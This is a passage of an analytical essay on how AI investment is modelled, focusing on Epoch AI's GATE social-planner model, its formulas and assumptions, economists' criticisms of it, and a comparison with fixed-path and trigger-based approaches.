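One imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, controls the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, AI chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary buildings and machines. The planner also decides how much computing power to use for training AI and how much for running it. The aim is to make the following total as large as possible:

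∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At that default, an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much after consumption doubles.

This formula gives the planner a reason not to invest everything. In standard growth theory, an investment is worthwhile if it returns at least β + η × (growth of consumption per person). The required return rises from about 9% when consumption grows 3% a year to 34% when it grows 20% a year, because people who will soon be rich gain little from becoming even richer.

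GATE's planner pays for chips by making everybody consume less, and it can't go bankrupt or be refused a loan. It counts all the benefits, whoever receives them. So GATE has no counterpart to the companies in Davidson's example, which create value but can't capture it.

Three things slow the planner down. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, the heat that computers give off sets a distant limit on their number, and fast expansion is expensive. Let x be the computing power added in a year as a fraction of what already exists. With GATE's default settings, new chips cost this multiple of their ordinary price:

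((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Adding half as much compute as the world already has costs 3.75 times the ordinary price per chip. Adding an equal amount costs 10 times as much per chip as the ordinary price, and adding twice as much costs 39 times. When the planner is adding compute quickly, adding twice as many chips costs about 16 times as much.

The default penalty looks too steep for recent years. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows as fast, x is about 1.2 after allowing for wear, and the cost under the formula is 14 times the ordinary price. Buyers have paid nothing close to that premium, probably because AI chips could take over capacity in existing factories. The penalty may be more realistic once that capacity runs out.

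### Why the planner spends before the payoff

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain GATE's large investments by the potential returns from full automation. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. It can therefore be worth spending a great deal to reach full automation sooner.

To see the scale, suppose that full automation is T years away and that each year of it is worth $50 trillion. Bringing it forward by one year is then worth, today:

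$50 trillion × e^(−rT)

With a discount rate r of 10%, close to the planner's required return in a normally growing economy, this comes to about $18 trillion if full automation is ten years away and $7 trillion if it is twenty years away. The planner compares these sums with the cost of bringing the date forward. AI's current capabilities affect the result only as evidence about T.

A private investor must multiply the result by the probability p that full automation will happen, and by the share s of the value they expect to keep. With p at 50% and s at 10%, a year's acceleration is worth about $0.9 trillion if full automation is ten years away, and about $0.12 trillion if it is thirty years away. An investor whose estimate moved from thirty years to ten would be willing to spend about seven times as much, even if AI had automated no more tasks.

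In GATE, AI can automate 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, and the share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and thinking for longer can make up for at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. With these default values, the largest run has to grow more than 200-fold before AI can automate any more tasks. A trigger at 12% would leave spending unchanged throughout this period. GATE's planner instead spends heavily from the first day, because the remaining tasks are valuable and automating them requires that much more compute.

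The penalty for fast expansion is another reason to start early. By the formula above, and ignoring improvements in chips, increasing the world's computing power tenfold in two years costs about twice as much as doing it in four.

With perfect foresight, the planner is already awake when the simulation begins. According to Epoch AI's launch post, also called *GATE* (2025), spending on the world's computing supply in the model exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times the actual level at the time, before AI generates much value. With the default settings, total investment in AI immediately reaches about 20% of output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho later gave a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of output.

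### When investors are unsure

GATE has an optional setting for a planner who doesn't know whether AI will ever automate everything. The user lists several possible automation curves and gives each a probability. All the curves are identical at first, but each of the false ones levels off at some share of tasks. When the largest run gets past the point where a curve should have levelled off and AI keeps improving, the planner rules that curve out and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion.

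For example, suppose the planner gives a 25% chance that automation stops at 20% of tasks, a 25% chance that it stops at 50%, and a 50% chance that it never stops. The probability of full automation rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 67%, once AI passes 20% of tasks, and to 100% once it passes 50%.

Potlogea and Ho tried a case with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. The planner puts the probability of full automation at 50% until AI reaches that mark, then at 100%. This brings back something like the FTM's wake-up, with a single moment of recognition. But the user chooses the beliefs that set its date, and the model calculates how much spending changes as a result.

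The planner also invests a lot before that moment. In the same test, Potlogea and Ho reduced the planner's estimate of the returns to research, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. With both changes, investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The cut in research returns alone barely changed the figure, possibly because it doesn't apply to buying chips.

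The company in the earlier example learns about demand by waiting a year before it builds a chip factory, but GATE's planner is uncertain whether the curve has levelled off and can find out only by doing a larger run. This gives the planner a reason to spend early, which partly offsets the risk of wasting the money.

In the uncertainty setting, the true curve always reaches full automation, so surprises can only make the planner more optimistic. The model can't represent investors who believed in full automation and turned out to be wrong. The planner in *GATE* also never revises the reduced estimate of research returns, and keeps to a single plan based on that mistaken estimate even as results turn out better than expected.

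### Comparison with actual spending

Actual capital spending on AI is nearly 1% of world output in 2026. It would have to grow about 25-fold to match GATE's default figure for 2025, which would take six years at the recent growth rate of about 70% a year. GATE's planner makes the whole increase at once.

Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be able to do physical work cheaply, follow the crowd, or assume that life will go on as normal. They also suggest that the model may be wrong in some important way that investors can see. Even so, they conclude that the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, without accounting for the harm that AI might do.

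That conclusion is hard to accept without knowing which explanation is right. If companies expect to keep only a tenth of the value, they may be investing sensibly for themselves but too little for society. If physical work turns out to be very hard to automate, the payoff is smaller than GATE assumes, and companies may be investing about the right amount. We can't tell the two cases apart from total spending.

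The economist Jessica Wachter works in the opposite direction. In a conference call with The Capitol Forum, she described using observed investment to estimate how much more productive the firms involved must have become, and then using that higher productivity to estimate GDP. She treats the firms as catching up with a productivity boom that has essentially already happened. Unlike the FTM and GATE, her method uses spending as evidence of what investors believe. The estimate therefore depends on the investors' judgement, which she acknowledged could be mistaken. If the investment were a bubble, the method would infer a productivity boom that had not happened.

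### Criticism of GATE

GATE's default simulation has the world economy growing 23% in 2027. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of that at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that housing, medicine and politics could adjust within two years. Benzell pointed out that such growth would require higher output from people who mine ore by hand or do low-paid cleaning work.

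Potlogea and Ho also think the 23% figure extremely unlikely, but they say the model is meant for general insights, not precise forecasts. That distinction matters more for investment than for growth, because the planner invests heavily only because it expects that growth. If the modelled growth is much too high, the recommended spending probably is too.

The high growth depends on how GATE combines tasks. It treats them as complements, so tasks that still need people limit how much the others can add to output. Even so, under the default settings, if unlimited AI workers did 30% of tasks and people moved to the other 70%, the economy's total labour input could multiply by up to about 2.5. Potlogea and Ho report growth of more than 20% a year by the time AI has automated 30% of tasks.

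Benzell and Fradkin object that GATE uses one number for how easily any task can substitute for any other. They doubt that anyone could estimate this number for tasks like trimming hedges and driving buses, although Fradkin admits that macroeconomists routinely make the same assumption. They also argue that automating a task may add very little. AI writes most of the transcript for their podcast, but without AI they would probably have no transcript. If much early automation is like this, investors get less revenue on the way to AGI than GATE implies.

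They also found the automation curve arbitrary and couldn't tell why 10% of tasks start out automated. *GATE* gives two reasons for the 10%. In the model's equations, the share of world output spent on computing implies about that level of automation, and a study of US jobs found a net change of about 10% in the work that people did between 1987 and 2017. The figure therefore includes the effects of decades of ordinary computing, which is why GATE can start above the FTM's 6% trigger before any wake-up has happened. These reasons don't support the rest of the curve, for which Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence.

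Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought the planner was a reasonable place to start, since a planner and a competitive market would make the same choices if markets were complete and inventors were paid for the benefits of their research. But he wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, which could have large effects on when AI arrives. He also doubted that real companies necessarily invest too little in research. They don't pay for the risks that AI creates for others, and they may overspend to get ahead in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

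He was also concerned that GATE holds the relationship between people and AI constant. An AI system that makes experienced workers more valuable today might supervise or replace them later. Investors who expected this would value the later stages of automation more than the early ones, but GATE cannot represent this.

Other critics think GATE is too cautious. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, and it can't produce an explosion in which AI improves its own software while the economy hardly changes. Potlogea and Ho say very rapid software progress is possible in the model only if the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

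They also tried slowing growth with the model's three optional settings, which account for uncertain investors, lower returns to research and workers who can't change jobs. When AI had automated 40% of tasks, the economy was still growing 12% a year, as fast as in East Asia's best years of the twentieth century. They worry that adding more and more of these settings would amount to choosing the answer in advance. This is a fair concern, but the same could be said of leaving the settings off by default.

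### Assumptions, tests and failures

| Approach | What the modeller has to supply | What can test it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | Growth rates, a ceiling and the dates of any slowdown | The cost of the largest run each year | Spending ignores what AI can do |
| Trigger (FTM) | A trigger level, growth rates before and after it, and ceilings | Growth in spending before and after AI reaches the trigger level | Nobody responds early, and then everybody responds at once |
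| Planner (GATE) | The value of automation, the cost of reaching it, and the planner's patience and beliefs | The level of spending today | The planner invests far more than real investors do |

A fixed path is the easiest to check and correct, because only one thing can be wrong. GATE is easy to check too, and its default settings fail immediately, but it has dozens of inputs and the failure doesn't show which one to change. A strange result can also come from an error in calculating the best investment plan, so GATE's developers compare that plan with a much simpler rule. The FTM is the hardest to test, since someone first has to decide whether AI can automate 6% of tasks.

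The three approaches also treat government policy differently. If a government announces a tax on AI chips that will start in five years, nothing changes on a fixed path or in the FTM until the modeller adjusts the growth rates by hand. Epoch AI designed GATE so that users can tax chips or cap the size of training runs, and a planner who knows about the tax changes their spending before it starts. The planner might buy more chips while they are cheap, or invest less because full automation will arrive later.

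None of the three produces a bust by itself. The FTM can't reverse wake-up, and GATE's true automation curve always reaches 100%. A modeller can write a bust into a fixed path, but has to choose its date and depth because the model doesn't determine them.
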